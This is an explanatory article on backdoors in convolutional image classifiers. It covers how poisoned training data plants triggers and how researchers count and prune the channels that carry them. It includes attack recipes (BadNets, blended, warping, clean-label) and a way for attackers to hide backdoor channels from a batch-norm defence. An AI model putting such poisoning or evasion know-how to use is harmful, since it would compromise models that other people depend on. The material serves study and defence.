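# How Few Units Carry a Backdoor in Convolutional Image Classifiers

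## Backdoors, channels and what is being counted

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input. In an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes), the trigger may be a small patch of pixels, a faint pattern over the whole picture or a slight distortion of it. When the trigger is present, the model outputs the target class, which the attacker chose in advance. The model classifies other pictures about as well as a normal model does, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor. Anyone who outsources training, downloads a ready-made network or trains on images from an untrusted source risks ending up with a backdoored model.

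Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass a picture through a stack of layers. Each layer has tens or hundreds of channels, which act roughly as pattern detectors. Since 2017 researchers have tried to find the channels behind a backdoor, partly to understand the attack and partly because deleting a few channels would be an easy repair. Published counts run from two channels to most of a layer. Much of that spread comes from researchers counting different units, dividing by different totals and running different tests, rather than from differences between the networks.

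### Planting a backdoor by poisoning the data

Attackers usually insert a backdoor by data poisoning: they tamper with the training images so that the network learns the backdoor during ordinary training. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied a random share of the training images, added a trigger to the copies, gave them false labels and trained the network on the enlarged set.

A version of this attack in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) is a good running example. It uses ResNet-18, a common network design with 18 main layers, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Wu and Wang put a 3-by-3 black-and-white checkerboard, which covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels, in the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images from the nine classes other than "plane", and relabelled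 those images "plane". On the full training set, this moves 250 of the 5,000 images in each of the nine classes to the plane class, which grows to 7,250. After 200 passes through the data, the network classified almost any picture with the checkerboard as a plane.

The network learns the patch because nothing else explains the labels. A truck with a checkerboard and a truck without one are otherwise alike, and *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) points out that a network can separate such pairs only by the trigger.

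The victim usually fixes the architecture, so the trigger detector has to share weights and channels with everything else the network does, which makes its location less obvious. Gu and colleagues observe that an attacker who could change the architecture would add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the normal answer when the trigger is detected. Such a backdoor would be easy to locate and remove.

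Clean accuracy is the share of images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly, 93.73% in the running example. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class, here 99.97%. Wu and Wang exclude images of planes, the target class, from the ASR because classifying them correctly would count as a successful attack. With ten equally large classes, including them would give even a perfectly repaired model an ASR of about 10%. Even with planes excluded, a model without a backdoor can have an ASR slightly above zero. If it misclassifies 6.27% of images and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will mistake about 0.7% of other images for planes.

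Some papers compute ASR differently. For a face-recognition attack, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) defines it as the fraction of all triggered test images that the model assigns to the target. For a traffic-sign attack that aims at any wrong answer, it uses one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered images to accuracy on clean ones. The paper also describes its repaired networks as immune to the attack, although the success rate on traffic signs was still 35%. Reducing an attack's success rate to 35% may require removing far fewer channels than reducing it to 1%.

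### The triggers that recur

The corner patch is the oldest trigger and still the most common; many authors call it "BadNets". Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel or a small pattern on handwritten digits, and a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on street signs.

A blended trigger is a faint pattern laid over the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), where adding about 50 poisoned samples to some 600,000 clean ones was enough to get an ASR above 90% in face recognition. For an image x and a trigger pattern t, the poisoned image is αt + (1 − α)x. Wu and Wang use random noise for t and set α to 0.2.

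Barni and colleagues' sinusoidal signal also covers the whole picture, but as regular stripes. They add Δ sin(2πjf/m) to each pixel in column j, where m is the number of columns, f the number of waves across the picture and Δ the strength. For traffic signs they set Δ to 20 and f to 6, which leaves the stripes barely visible.

Barni and colleagues also left the labels unchanged, which makes theirs a clean-label attack. The attacker marks only images that already belong to the target class, so nobody checking the data will find a truck labelled "plane". Clean-label attacks need more poisoned images because the network can recognise a marked plane without using the mark. In Barni and colleagues' digit experiments, the attack weakened rapidly once fewer than 20% of the target digit's images carried the signal. Wu and Wang marked 80% of the planes in both of their clean-label attacks, which is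 4,000 images on the full training set, compared with 2,250 in the running example. One of these attacks puts checkerboards in all four corners and adds small perturbations that make the marked planes harder to recognise, so that the network learns to rely more on the checkerboards.

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) warp the image instead of adding anything to it. They draw random shifts on a coarse grid, smooth them into a warping field that covers the whole image, and apply the same field to every poisoned image. At first, their networks learned pixel-level artefacts of the procedure instead of the warp. To make the network respond specifically to the chosen warp, they added training images with randomly altered warps and correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached an ASR of 99.55% with 94.15% clean accuracy.

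Other triggers change from image to image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), a second network generates a pattern for each image, and training discourages the classifier from responding to one image's pattern on another. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) uses "dynamic" and "sample-specific" for any trigger that is a function of the input image. Elsewhere, "sample-specific" often means SSBA, a 2021 attack that makes invisible changes. Papers use these labels loosely. For example, *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lists WaNet among the dynamic triggers, although it applies the same warping field to every image and only the resulting pixel changes differ.

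Attacks differ in their targets too. In an all-to-one attack, the network assigns every triggered picture to a single class, as in the running example. In an all-to-all attack, it assigns a triggered picture of class y to class y + 1, and the last class wraps round to the first. A channel that only raises the score for "plane" can serve an all-to-one attack but not, on its own, an all-to-all attack, because the target class then depends on what the picture shows.

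### What a channel is

A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the input values underneath, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The results from each filter form one channel, which is a map of where that filter's pattern occurs.

In the digit classifier of Gu and colleagues, the second convolutional layer takes 16 maps from the previous layer and applies 32 filters of 16 × 5 × 5 weights each. Each filter produces an 8 × 8 map, so the layer has 32 channels, 2,048 positions and 12,800 filter weights. The question "how many units carry the backdoor" could refer to any of these.

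The convolution is followed by an activation function, which in most of these networks is ReLU. ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a channel can be zero across a whole image if its pattern does not occur. Liu and colleagues call a unit active when its output is above zero and dormant when it is exactly zero. In practice, they rank units by their average output over many clean images and treat the low-ranked ones as dormant.

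Most modern networks also insert batch normalization between the convolution and the ReLU. It brings each channel's values to a standard mean and spread, then applies a scale and a shift learned in training. This complicates any test that alters a filter. Wu and Wang found that the normalization can cancel a change such as making all of a filter's weights and its bias 40% larger, so they alter the scale and shift instead. Zheng and colleagues, who judge channels by their weights, treat the convolution and the normalization as a single operation.

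Pruning a channel means setting either its weights or its output to zero, and the two can give different results. Wu and Wang zero the weights but keep the bias to preserve clean accuracy, so a pruned channel may still output a nonzero constant. That constant carries no information about the image to later layers, which is what matters for the attack.

### Few out of how many

Most authors in this field use "neuron" to mean a whole output channel. Liu and colleagues state in a footnote that when they prune a neuron, the layer loses one output channel. Gu and colleagues instead use the word for one position in the map, with all neurons in a channel sharing a filter. The small digit layer above has 2,048 neurons by their definition and 32 by the more common one.

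Wu and Wang report 4,810 neurons and about 11 million parameters for ResNet-18. The neuron count matches the standard design, which has 4,800 convolutional output channels, including those on the shortcut connections, and ten class outputs. That averages more than 2,000 weights per neuron, so a backdoor that involves five channels may involve ten thousand weights or more. Five channels are about 0.1% of the network's channels but 1% of the 512 in its last convolutional layer. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, while Wu and Wang pruned the whole network, so their percentages can't be compared without conversion.

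The count can depend on which layer is examined. Wu and Wang trained a small network on handwritten digits, with a square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The network had 48 channels in two convolutional layers and 512 units in a fully connected layer, where every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. The ASR was 99.99% before pruning. They then ran their pruning method three times, each time on a different part of the network.

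| Where they pruned | Units removed | Units available | ASR afterwards | Clean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers only | 2 | 48 | 0.43% | 99.04% |
| Fully connected layer only | 150 | 512 | 4.42% | 92.48% |
| Whole network | 8 | 560 | 0.32% | 99.22% |

The same backdoor took 2, 8 or 150 units to remove. The two channels are 4% of the convolutional units and 0.4% of the whole network. Wu and Wang suspect that a simple trigger like this square sits mostly in the early layers, which would explain why pruning later layers is so clumsy. A toy network trained on digits can't show whether the same holds for triggers that use warps or generated patterns.

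### Responding, being needed, being enough

Even with the unit and the total fixed, "the channels that carry the backdoor" can mean three things.

The channels that carry a backdoor can mean the channels that respond to the trigger. To find them, one runs the same pictures through the network with and without the checkerboard trigger and compares the outputs channel by channel. Zheng and colleagues call the average difference trigger-activated change. The phrase can also mean the channels one must remove to stop the attack, which one tests by pruning them and measuring the attack success rate (ASR) again. Or it can mean the channels that are enough to cause the attack. To test this, one raises those channels' activations by hand on a clean picture of a truck and checks whether the network classifies it as a plane.

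The number of channels that respond to a trigger, the number that must be removed to stop the attack, and the number that must be activated to cause it can differ within one network. Suppose 40 channels in a layer become active when the checkerboard appears, but only ten of them feed the score for "plane", and "plane" wins whenever at least six of those ten are active. Then 40 channels respond, removing five of the ten stops the attack because only five remain, and activating six is enough to cause it. If all 40 take their signal from a single channel in an earlier layer, someone who searches the whole network can stop the attack by removing that one channel.

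Researchers have often conflated these meanings. Liu and colleagues describe "backdoor neurons" that the attack has co-opted both to recognise the trigger and to cause the misbehaviour. At that point they support the claim by comparing average activity on clean and triggered images, which is evidence only of recognition. They later prune channels, starting with those least active on clean images, but the first ones removed are inactive on both clean and triggered images. The number removed by the time the attack fails therefore includes many channels that had no part in the attack.

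Wu and Wang's result for two channels in a digit classifier has the opposite limitation. Removing both channels stops the attack, so the smallest set whose removal stops it has at most two channels. The test doesn't show how many channels respond to the square, or whether raising the activations of those two on a clean digit would produce the target class.

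## Comparing channel activity with and without the trigger

The channels that respond to a trigger are the easiest to find. Anyone who has the trigger and can read the network's internal values can quickly compare those values on clean and triggered images, without pruning or retraining. But some of the papers below show that a channel responds to the trigger and then conclude, with too little evidence, that the attack needs that channel.

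### Units that only the trigger activates

Gu and colleagues made such a comparison in 2017 on a traffic-sign detector. The detector used Faster R-CNN, which locates objects in a photograph and then classifies them, to sort US signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The researchers trained it to give a random wrong answer whenever the trigger appeared on a sign. With a yellow square as the trigger, it correctly classified 86.4% of clean signs and 1.3% of signs with the square.

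Gu and colleagues then averaged the activity of the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, over clean signs and over triggered signs, and plotted the difference. Three groups of units stood out. They describe these units as active if and only if the trigger is present, and all the others as unaffected by it. This gave later authors the idea that a backdoor uses capacity the network otherwise leaves idle.

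The paper gives no count of the units in the three groups. One guess is that each group is one whole channel, since Gu and colleagues use "neuron" for a single position in a map. That would make three channels out of 256, or about 1%. "If and only if" is stronger than a plot of averages can support, because a unit that responds to a few clean signs will still have a low average.

Whether channels dedicated to the backdoor were found depended on the layer examined. In digit classifiers with an all-to-all backdoor, Gu and colleagues inspected the 16 first-layer filters by eye and found some that appeared to detect only the trigger. They found no such filters in the early layers of the traffic-sign networks. They suggest that, because signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles, the network may build its trigger detector gradually over several layers. Someone who examined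 only the early layers of the traffic-sign network would have concluded that no channel was dedicated to the backdoor.

Gu and colleagues also tried strengthening the units they had found. In their experiment, a user keeps the convolutional layers of the backdoored US network and retrains the rest on clean Swedish signs. Without strengthening, the same units still responded to the trigger, and accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. Multiplying the units' input weights by 20 before the retraining lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, and multiplying them by 100 lowered it to 30.8%. So the units influence the output, which a plot of activity could not have shown. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3% and 59.4%. This suggests that clean signs activate these units a little too, since strengthening units that ignored clean signs should not have lowered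 that accuracy.

### Trigger-activated change

Zheng and colleagues turned the comparison into a single number for each channel. Take a set D of |D| test images. Write F_k(x) for the map that channel k produces from image x, and δ(x) for the same image with the trigger added. The trigger-activated change (TAC) of channel k is

TAC_k = (1/|D|) Σ ‖F_k(x) − F_k(δ(x))‖₂

where the sum runs over the images in D. The double bars mean: subtract the two maps position by position, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

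Suppose a layer has four channels, each with a map of two positions, and the test uses two images, a truck and a frog.

| Channel | Truck, clean → triggered | Frog, clean → triggered | Change, truck | Change, frog | TAC | Change in average activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) → (0, 6) | (0, 0) → (0, 8) | 6 | 8 | 7 | +3.5 |
| 2 | (5, 5) → (5, 5) | (4, 6) → (4, 7) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
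| 3 | (3, 0) → (0, 4) | (4, 0) → (0, 3) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | (2, 6) → (2, 2) | (1, 5) → (1, 3) | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1.5 |

For channel 3 and the truck, the differences are 3 and −4, so the change is √(9 + 16) = 5. Channel 1 is like the units Gu and colleagues describe, inactive until the trigger appears. Channel 2 is the most active on clean images and hardly changes when the trigger is added. Channel 3 has a high TAC even though its average activity stays the same, because the trigger moves the activity from one position to the other. In channel 4 the trigger lowers the activity, which increases TAC as much as an equal rise would.

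TAC values are hard to compare between layers. A change of 1 at every position gives a TAC of 32 on a 32 by 32 map and 4 on a 4 by 4 map, so early layers can score higher just because their maps are larger. The definition also uses the channel's output before ReLU. If a trigger raises a value from −8 to −1 and ReLU follows directly, the channel gets a substantial TAC even though later layers receive zero with or without the trigger.

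Zheng and colleagues computed TAC for every layer of a ResNet-18 they had trained on CIFAR-10 with an all-to-one BadNets trigger. In some layers, a few channels had extremely high values while the rest stayed low. They call these outliers "potential backdoor channels" and use them mainly to show that a sensitivity score computed from the weights alone picks out much the same channels. They present the outliers in a scatter plot without setting a cut-off, so the experiment doesn't give an exact number of backdoor channels.

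### Two humps instead of one

Because TAC measures an average change, a channel that shifts slightly for every triggered image could have the same TAC as one that shifts enormously for a tenth of them. In a second paper, *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), Zheng, Tang and the same two colleagues therefore looked at the whole distribution of a channel's values.

*How Few Units Carry a Backdoor in Convolutional Image Classifiers* records one number per channel for each image, the largest value in the channel's map before ReLU. The paper calls this number the pre-activation and measures it before ReLU because ReLU would set all negative values to zero. It then plots one histogram of the values for 1,000 images with the trigger and another for 1,000 images without it. In an ordinary channel of a backdoored ResNet-18, the two histograms nearly coincide and form one roughly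 bell-shaped hump. In a typical backdoor channel, the values for triggered images form a separate hump, well away from the one for clean images.

The central limit theorem partly justifies the bell shape. Each value in a map is a sum of weighted inputs, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution if the inputs are numerous and only weakly related. But this argument holds best for wide networks with random weights, and it applies to single values, whereas the study uses the largest value in each map. For trained networks, the single hump is mostly an empirical finding.

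Written out, the assumption is that a channel's pre-activations on a poisoned training set follow

(1 − ρ) N(μ, σ²) + ρ N(μ̂, σ̂²)

where ρ is the share of poisoned images, N(μ, σ²) is the normal distribution of the clean images, with mean μ and variance σ², and N(μ̂, σ̂²) is that of the triggered ones. In backdoor channels the two means lie far apart, and in all others they almost coincide. Zheng and colleagues say openly that their methods work only when this holds.

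*UNIT* (2024), a later paper on repairing backdoored networks, found a similar separation when it compared activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images in a ResNet-18. The selected backdoor neurons had much higher activations on the triggered images, while in a clean model the two distributions were indistinguishable. This control matters because any visible patch will change some channels in a clean model too. But the comparison covers neurons already selected as backdoor neurons, so it confirms the pattern without showing how many neurons carry the backdoor.

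### Turning the humps into a pruning rule

Zheng and colleagues propose two ways to find the two-humped channels, for defenders who hold different data.

Entropy-based pruning is for someone who has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which images in it are poisoned. It relies on differential entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a continuous quantity is:

h = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz

where p is the probability density. Among all distributions with the same variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy. If one rescales every channel's values to mean 0 and variance 1, a one-humped channel should therefore come out close to the maximum, which is about 1.42 with natural logarithms, and a two-humped channel should come out lower.

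A hypothetical channel shows the size of the effect. Suppose its activity has mean 0 on clean images and mean 10 on triggered images, with variance 1 in both cases, and 10% of the training images are poisoned. The mixture then has mean 1 and variance 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 10. Most of that variance comes from the gap between the two humps, so after rescaling, each hump is narrow and the space between them is mostly empty. The entropy drops to about 0.59.

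Batch-norm pruning suits a defender who has only the finished model and some clean images. During training, a batch-normalization layer keeps a running mean and variance for each channel, which it later uses to process new images. If the training set was poisoned, the stored values for a backdoor channel reflect its activity both with and without the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network, recomputes the mean and variance, and looks for channels where the new values differ from the stored ones.

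To measure the disagreement, Zheng and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For two normal distributions it has a closed form:

D_KL = log(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²) / (2σ̃²) − 1/2

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on clean images, and μ̃ and σ̃ are those in the batch-normalization record. If the invented channel's record reflects the mixture, then μ = 0, σ = 1, μ̃ = 1 and σ̃² = 10, and the divergence is about 1.15 + 0.10 − 0.50 = 0.75. An unaffected channel has a divergence close to zero.

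The example may make the method look more sensitive than it is. Batch normalization records the values at all positions of a map, not just the largest, so a small corner patch may barely change the record. In one late layer of the BadNets network, the plotted divergences run only from 0 to about 0.002. The method can still work because it compares each channel with the others in its layer, pruning those whose divergence is more than u standard deviations above the layer's average. The entropy rule prunes channels whose entropy is more than u standard deviations below the average. On CIFAR-10, u is 3 for both rules.

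A rule of this kind can flag channels even in a network with no backdoor. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 0.13% of channels would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean on one side, or roughly six of the 4,800 in a ResNet-18. The number of flagged channels is therefore a poor estimate of the number that carry the backdoor.

### How many channels the rules had to remove

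Zheng and colleagues tested both rules on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. They poisoned 10% of the training images and used 500 clean images for the batch-norm rule. For the all-to-one BadNets attack, the ASR fell from 100% to 0.86% with entropy pruning and to 1.60% with batch-norm pruning. Clean accuracy was 93.86% before pruning, 93.88% after entropy pruning and 93.60% after batch-norm pruning.

The study's appendix also gives the number of channels removed when the threshold u is loosened until the ASR is only just below 10%. The table shows both results. Refool, the attack in the last row, uses faint reflections, like those in a window pane, as its trigger.

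| Attack | ASR before | ASR at u = 3, entropy | ASR at u = 3, batch norm | Channels removed for ASR below 10%, entropy | Channels removed for ASR below 10%, batch norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 100.00% | 0.86% | 1.60% | 2 | 3 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 93.89% | 0.61% | 0.72% | 7 | 10 |
| Blended | 99.62% | 2.24% | 2.71% | 2 | 2 |
| Input-aware | 97.91% | 0.94% | 0.64% | 10 | 6 |
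| WaNet | 99.67% | 2.80% | 3.39% | 43 | 13 |
| Clean-label | 98.83% | 0.91% | 7.03% | 19 | 71 |
| Refool | 98.40% | 8.90% | 6.48% | 79 | 6 |

Removing two of about 4,800 channels, or 0.04%, lowered the BadNets ASR to 5.22%. For this attack, comparing activity therefore leads to a very small set of channels whose removal disables the backdoor. The counts, however, come from pruning channels in an order based on activity until the ASR had fallen far enough.

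For the other attacks, the counts depend as much on the ranking as on the backdoor. Disabling Refool took the removal of 79 channels with one ranking rule and 6 with the other, in what should be the same kind of network. If removing 6 is enough, most of the 79 were unnecessary. For WaNet, Wu and Wang's perturbation method reduced the ASR to 1.31% by removing three channels, compared with 13 and 43 here. Each count is an upper bound on the fewest channels that must be removed to disable the backdoor, and some of the bounds are loose.

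Neither rule reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points on any of the seven attacks. The study's text gives an ASR below 1%, but its results are that low for only some of the attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, both rules worked well against most attacks, but Refool's ASR was still 17% under one rule and 24% under the other. The two BadNets figures for Tiny-ImageNet, 0.86% and 1.60%, match those for CIFAR-10 to two decimals, which may be a copying error.

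These statistics also depend on the share of poisoned images. If only 1% of the training images carry the trigger, the entropy of the invented channel above rises from 0.59 to about 1.13, close to the 1.42 of a normal channel, and its KL divergence falls from 0.75 to about 0.10. The channel reacts to the trigger exactly as before, but there are too few triggered images to distort the statistics much. Entropy pruning still reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.91% at this poisoning rate. Refool kept an ASR of 24% with entropy pruning and 21% with batch-norm pruning. Zheng and colleagues suspect that its two humps lie closer together.

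### The largest activation in a map

The pre-activation study keeps only the largest value in each map, a choice that an earlier paper had compared with the alternatives. In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which later papers often cite under the name of Hao Cheng, Xu, Liu and colleagues put a small square on German traffic signs and trained AlexNet, an older convolutional design, to sort the signs into 43 classes. They summarised the activity in the last convolutional layer, which has 128 channels, in three ways: the sum of the absolute values (the ℓ1 norm, which ranks maps of equal size in the same order as their average absolute value), the square root of the sum of squares (ℓ2), and the largest absolute value (ℓ∞).

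Adding the trigger raised the top of the range for all three measures, most of all for the largest value. Xu and colleagues show this with histograms but don't derive it. A likely reason is that a small trigger activates only a small part of the map. For example, suppose a clean sign produces a 1 at every position of an 8 by 8 map, and a triggered sign produces a 30 at one position and zeros elsewhere. The sum is higher for the clean map (64 against 30), but the root of the sum of squares is higher for the triggered map (30 against 8), and so is the largest value (30 against 1).

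The heat maps that Xu and colleagues made with Grad-CAM fit this reading. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of a picture that most raise the score of a chosen class, and in the backdoored network, the highlighted area for the target class lay on the trigger. A trigger that covers the whole picture, such as a blended pattern or a warp, need not produce a single sharp peak, so the advantage of using the largest value may not carry over to those attacks.

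The measure worked poorly as a basis for pruning. Xu and colleagues removed channels of the last convolutional layer whose largest activation exceeded a threshold. They started the threshold at 32.3, the highest activation on clean images, and gradually lowered it. At a threshold of 7, the ASR had fallen from 81.61% to 48.42% and clean accuracy from 96.91% to 95.21%. At 6, the ASR was still 42.99% and clean accuracy had dropped to 91.38%. They do not report how many channels they removed.

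When Zheng and colleagues tested the rule on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, it failed against the standard attack, all-to-one BadNets, whose ASR stayed at 100%. The ASR of the all-to-all version fell to 6.67%, but WaNet, the blended trigger, Refool and the clean-label attack all stayed above 98%. These results come from a competitor, and the test gave each rival defence 500 clean images. Such images may reveal little to a rule that looks for unusually strong responses to a trigger. Still, a clear separation between histograms in one AlexNet didn't lead to a reliable way of locating the backdoor elsewhere.

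### What a change in activity leaves open

Computing TAC requires the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have. Zheng and colleagues point this out and offer TAC as a tool for studying backdoors, not for removing them. Each workaround adds an assumption. Xu and colleagues reconstructed a trigger by searching for a small pattern that pushes images into a given class. For the true target class, the result closely resembled the original square, which is encouraging for small patches. Entropy pruning needs the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a finished model won't have.

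The batch-norm rule needs only clean images, and as few as ten were enough against BadNets, the blended trigger and the clean-label attack. But it relies on each layer's recorded mean and variance, which the attacker may have supplied. Zheng and colleagues show that an attacker can replace these with the values for clean images, then adjust the layer's scale and shift to compensate. The network still computes the same function and the same channels respond to the trigger, but the rule no longer detects them.

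An attacker who controls training can also try to shrink the difference in activity. Zheng and colleagues tested two existing attacks that penalise differences between the internal features of clean and triggered images. Against one, entropy pruning reduced the ASR from 98.48% to 3.26%, but batch-norm pruning left it at 36.15%. Against the other, entropy pruning left the ASR at 24.65% and batch-norm pruning left it at 37.4%. Both attacks reduced clean accuracy somewhat, and neither removed the difference completely. A network that classifies triggered images differently has to represent the trigger somewhere, though it can do so less conspicuously than an ordinary BadNets model.

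A channel whose activity changes a lot when the trigger is added may still have nothing to do with the wrong answer. For example, a channel that detects sharp black-and-white edges will react to a checkerboard in any network, backdoored or not. A channel's effect on the output depends on the change multiplied by the weights that later layers give it. In the toy layer, channel 1 has a TAC of 7 and channel 2 has a TAC of 0.5. If the next layer gives channel 1 a weight of 0.1 and channel 2 a weight of 20 in the score for "plane", channel 1 can contribute up to about 0.7 to that score and channel 2 up to 10. Zheng and colleagues checked their rules in a few layers by removing channels one at a time. The flagged channels included those whose removal weakened the attack most, along with some false positives.

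## Pruning channels that are quiet on clean images

A defender without the trigger can still look for channels that are quiet on clean images. In 2018, Liu and colleagues based a repair on Gu and colleagues' observation that some units respond only to the trigger. Removing the quiet channels should also remove the backdoor.

### The procedure and its first results

The defender runs clean images through the network, records each channel's average activity, and prunes the channels one by one, starting with the quietest. The defender measures clean accuracy after each removal and stops once it has dropped by more than a fixed amount, 4% in these experiments. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, because later layers represent features more sparsely and removing a channel there changes the network's behaviour more.

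They tried this on three networks. DeepID, a face-recognition network, learned to identify 1,283 people from 100 images each. The attackers added a particular pair of sunglasses to the faces of 180 people and labelled the altered images as one target person. An AlexNet learned to recognise spoken digits from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. In this all-to-all attack, the trigger was a noise pattern that made the network label each digit as the next one. The third network was a Faster R-CNN with the backdoor from Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign attack, which used a Post-it note as the trigger.

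Liu and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, a short round of further training on clean data, both alone and after pruning. They call the combination fine-pruning.

| Network | Clean accuracy at the start | ASR at the start | ASR after pruning | ASR after fine-tuning alone | ASR after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepID, faces | 97.8% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlexNet, speech | 99.0% | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
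| Faster R-CNN, signs | 84.9% | 98% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The traffic-sign figures use the paper's separate definition of ASR, which counts any wrong answer as a success. If the pruned network classified 81% of clean signs correctly, an ASR of 35% means that the Post-it lowered this accuracy by 35%, to about 53%. Some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to the backdoor, since a Post-it can hide part of a sign.

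### Why the attack fails so late

The attack was unaffected until Liu and colleagues had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels, depending on the network. The ASR then collapsed, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. In the AlexNet, whose last convolutional layer has 256 channels, that range would be 174 to 210 channels.

Liu and colleagues divide the curve into three phases. The defender first removes channels that respond to neither clean nor triggered images, which changes neither clean accuracy nor the ASR. The defender then removes channels that respond only to the trigger, so the ASR falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, the defender starts removing channels that respond to clean images, and pruning stops when clean accuracy drops.

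On this account, the threshold can be far higher than the backdoor's share of the layer. Suppose a layer has 100 channels, of which 70 respond to nothing, 6 respond only to the trigger and 24 respond to clean images. Pruning them in that order stops the attack between the 71st and 76th removals. The threshold is then as high as 76%, but the backdoor occupies only 6% of the layer, which is the width of the steep drop. Liu and colleagues plot the drop for each network but don't report its width, so the 2018 results don't include a count of backdoor channels.

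Even the width of the drop is a safe upper limit on the number of backdoor channels only if the channels removed earlier don't respond to the trigger, and ranking by clean activity can't guarantee that. In the example, the first 76 channels all average zero on clean images, so the six backdoor channels won't necessarily come after the other 70. Suppose that ties are broken at random and the attack works as long as any two of the six remain. The attack will then fail when the fifth backdoor channel is removed, which happens on average at about the 55th removal. The drop will be one channel wide even though the backdoor has six channels.

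The attack may therefore have collapsed late because the backdoor channels were slightly active on clean images and so were pruned after the completely silent ones. Or the backdoor may have had so many duplicate channels that the attack survived until nearly all of them were gone. The thresholds show that the most active 18% to 32% of each layer could handle clean images almost as well as the full layer, while sustaining little of the attack.

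### Silent or just quieter

Fine-tuning can test whether backdoor channels are dormant. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. If a channel's output stays at zero on every clean image, small changes to its weights don't affect the error, so training on clean images doesn't change those weights. Liu and colleagues use this argument to explain why fine-tuning alone often fails, as it did on the traffic signs.

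On the face network, however, fine-tuning alone reduced the attack success rate to zero. This is hard to reconcile with the dormancy account, because the paper uses the same network to illustrate backdoor channels that are quiet on clean images. Either those channels were somewhat active on ordinary faces, or fine-tuning disabled them indirectly, by changing the earlier layers that feed them or by strengthening competing channels.

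The activation comparison in *UNIT* doesn't establish whether backdoor channels are quiet on clean images, because a channel can respond far more strongly to the trigger and still be active without it. Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor could work by suppressing channels that clean images activate, or by driving them to unusually high values. They also built an attack that trains clean and triggered behaviour into the same channels.

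### Spare capacity

Liu and colleagues attribute dormancy to spare capacity, reasoning that a network that learns a backdoor without losing clean accuracy must have had room for it. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) supports this with experiments in federated learning, where many participants train one shared model. Backdoors were harder to insert into thinner networks. In one task, they were easy to insert into models with a width of 100 or more but hard to insert into narrower ones, which also performed worse on the main task.

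*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) states the idea as a theorem. It defines the memorization capacity of a family of classifiers as, roughly, the number of extra sets of inputs, irrelevant to ordinary data, that they can memorize on top of the correct classifier. If this capacity is above zero for triggered images, a backdoor attack exists, and a capacity of k allows k attacks at once. The theorem concerns the functions a family of classifiers can represent, not the channels that compute them, so a network with no idle channels could still represent the extra behaviour through small adjustments to channels it uses all the time.

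Finding idle channels in a backdoored network also does not show that the backdoor is in them. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work on reducing the computation networks need had already found that many channels can be removed without loss of accuracy. *TrojanDam* (2025) provides evidence that redundant neurons can hold a backdoor. In federated learning, attackers who avoided the most frequently updated neurons got high backdoor accuracy, because honest participants' updates rarely conflicted with theirs. But those attackers steered the backdoor into redundant neurons on purpose, and someone who only poisons the training data has no such control.

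### Replications on ResNet-18

Two groups, Wu and Wang, and Zheng and colleagues, used fine-pruning as a baseline for their own defences. Both tested it on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) that remained. Wu and Wang's figures are averages of five runs, and their fine-tuning column uses the lower of two learning rates. In the Trojan attack, the attacker optimises a trigger to excite chosen neurons and then retrains the network.

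| Attack | Wu and Wang, fine-tuning alone | Wu and Wang, fine-pruning | Zheng and colleagues, fine-tuning alone | Zheng and colleagues, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 11.70% | 5.34% | 2.16% | 2.97% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | – | – | 60.76% | 66.82% |
| Blended | 47.17% | 65.39% | 70.27% | 3.24% |
| Clean-label, corner patches | 12.51% | 3.40% | 0.39% | 93.21% |
| Sinusoidal | 0.40% | 0.32% | – | – |
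| Input-aware, all-to-one | 0.99% | 20.73% | 9.52% | 21.33% |
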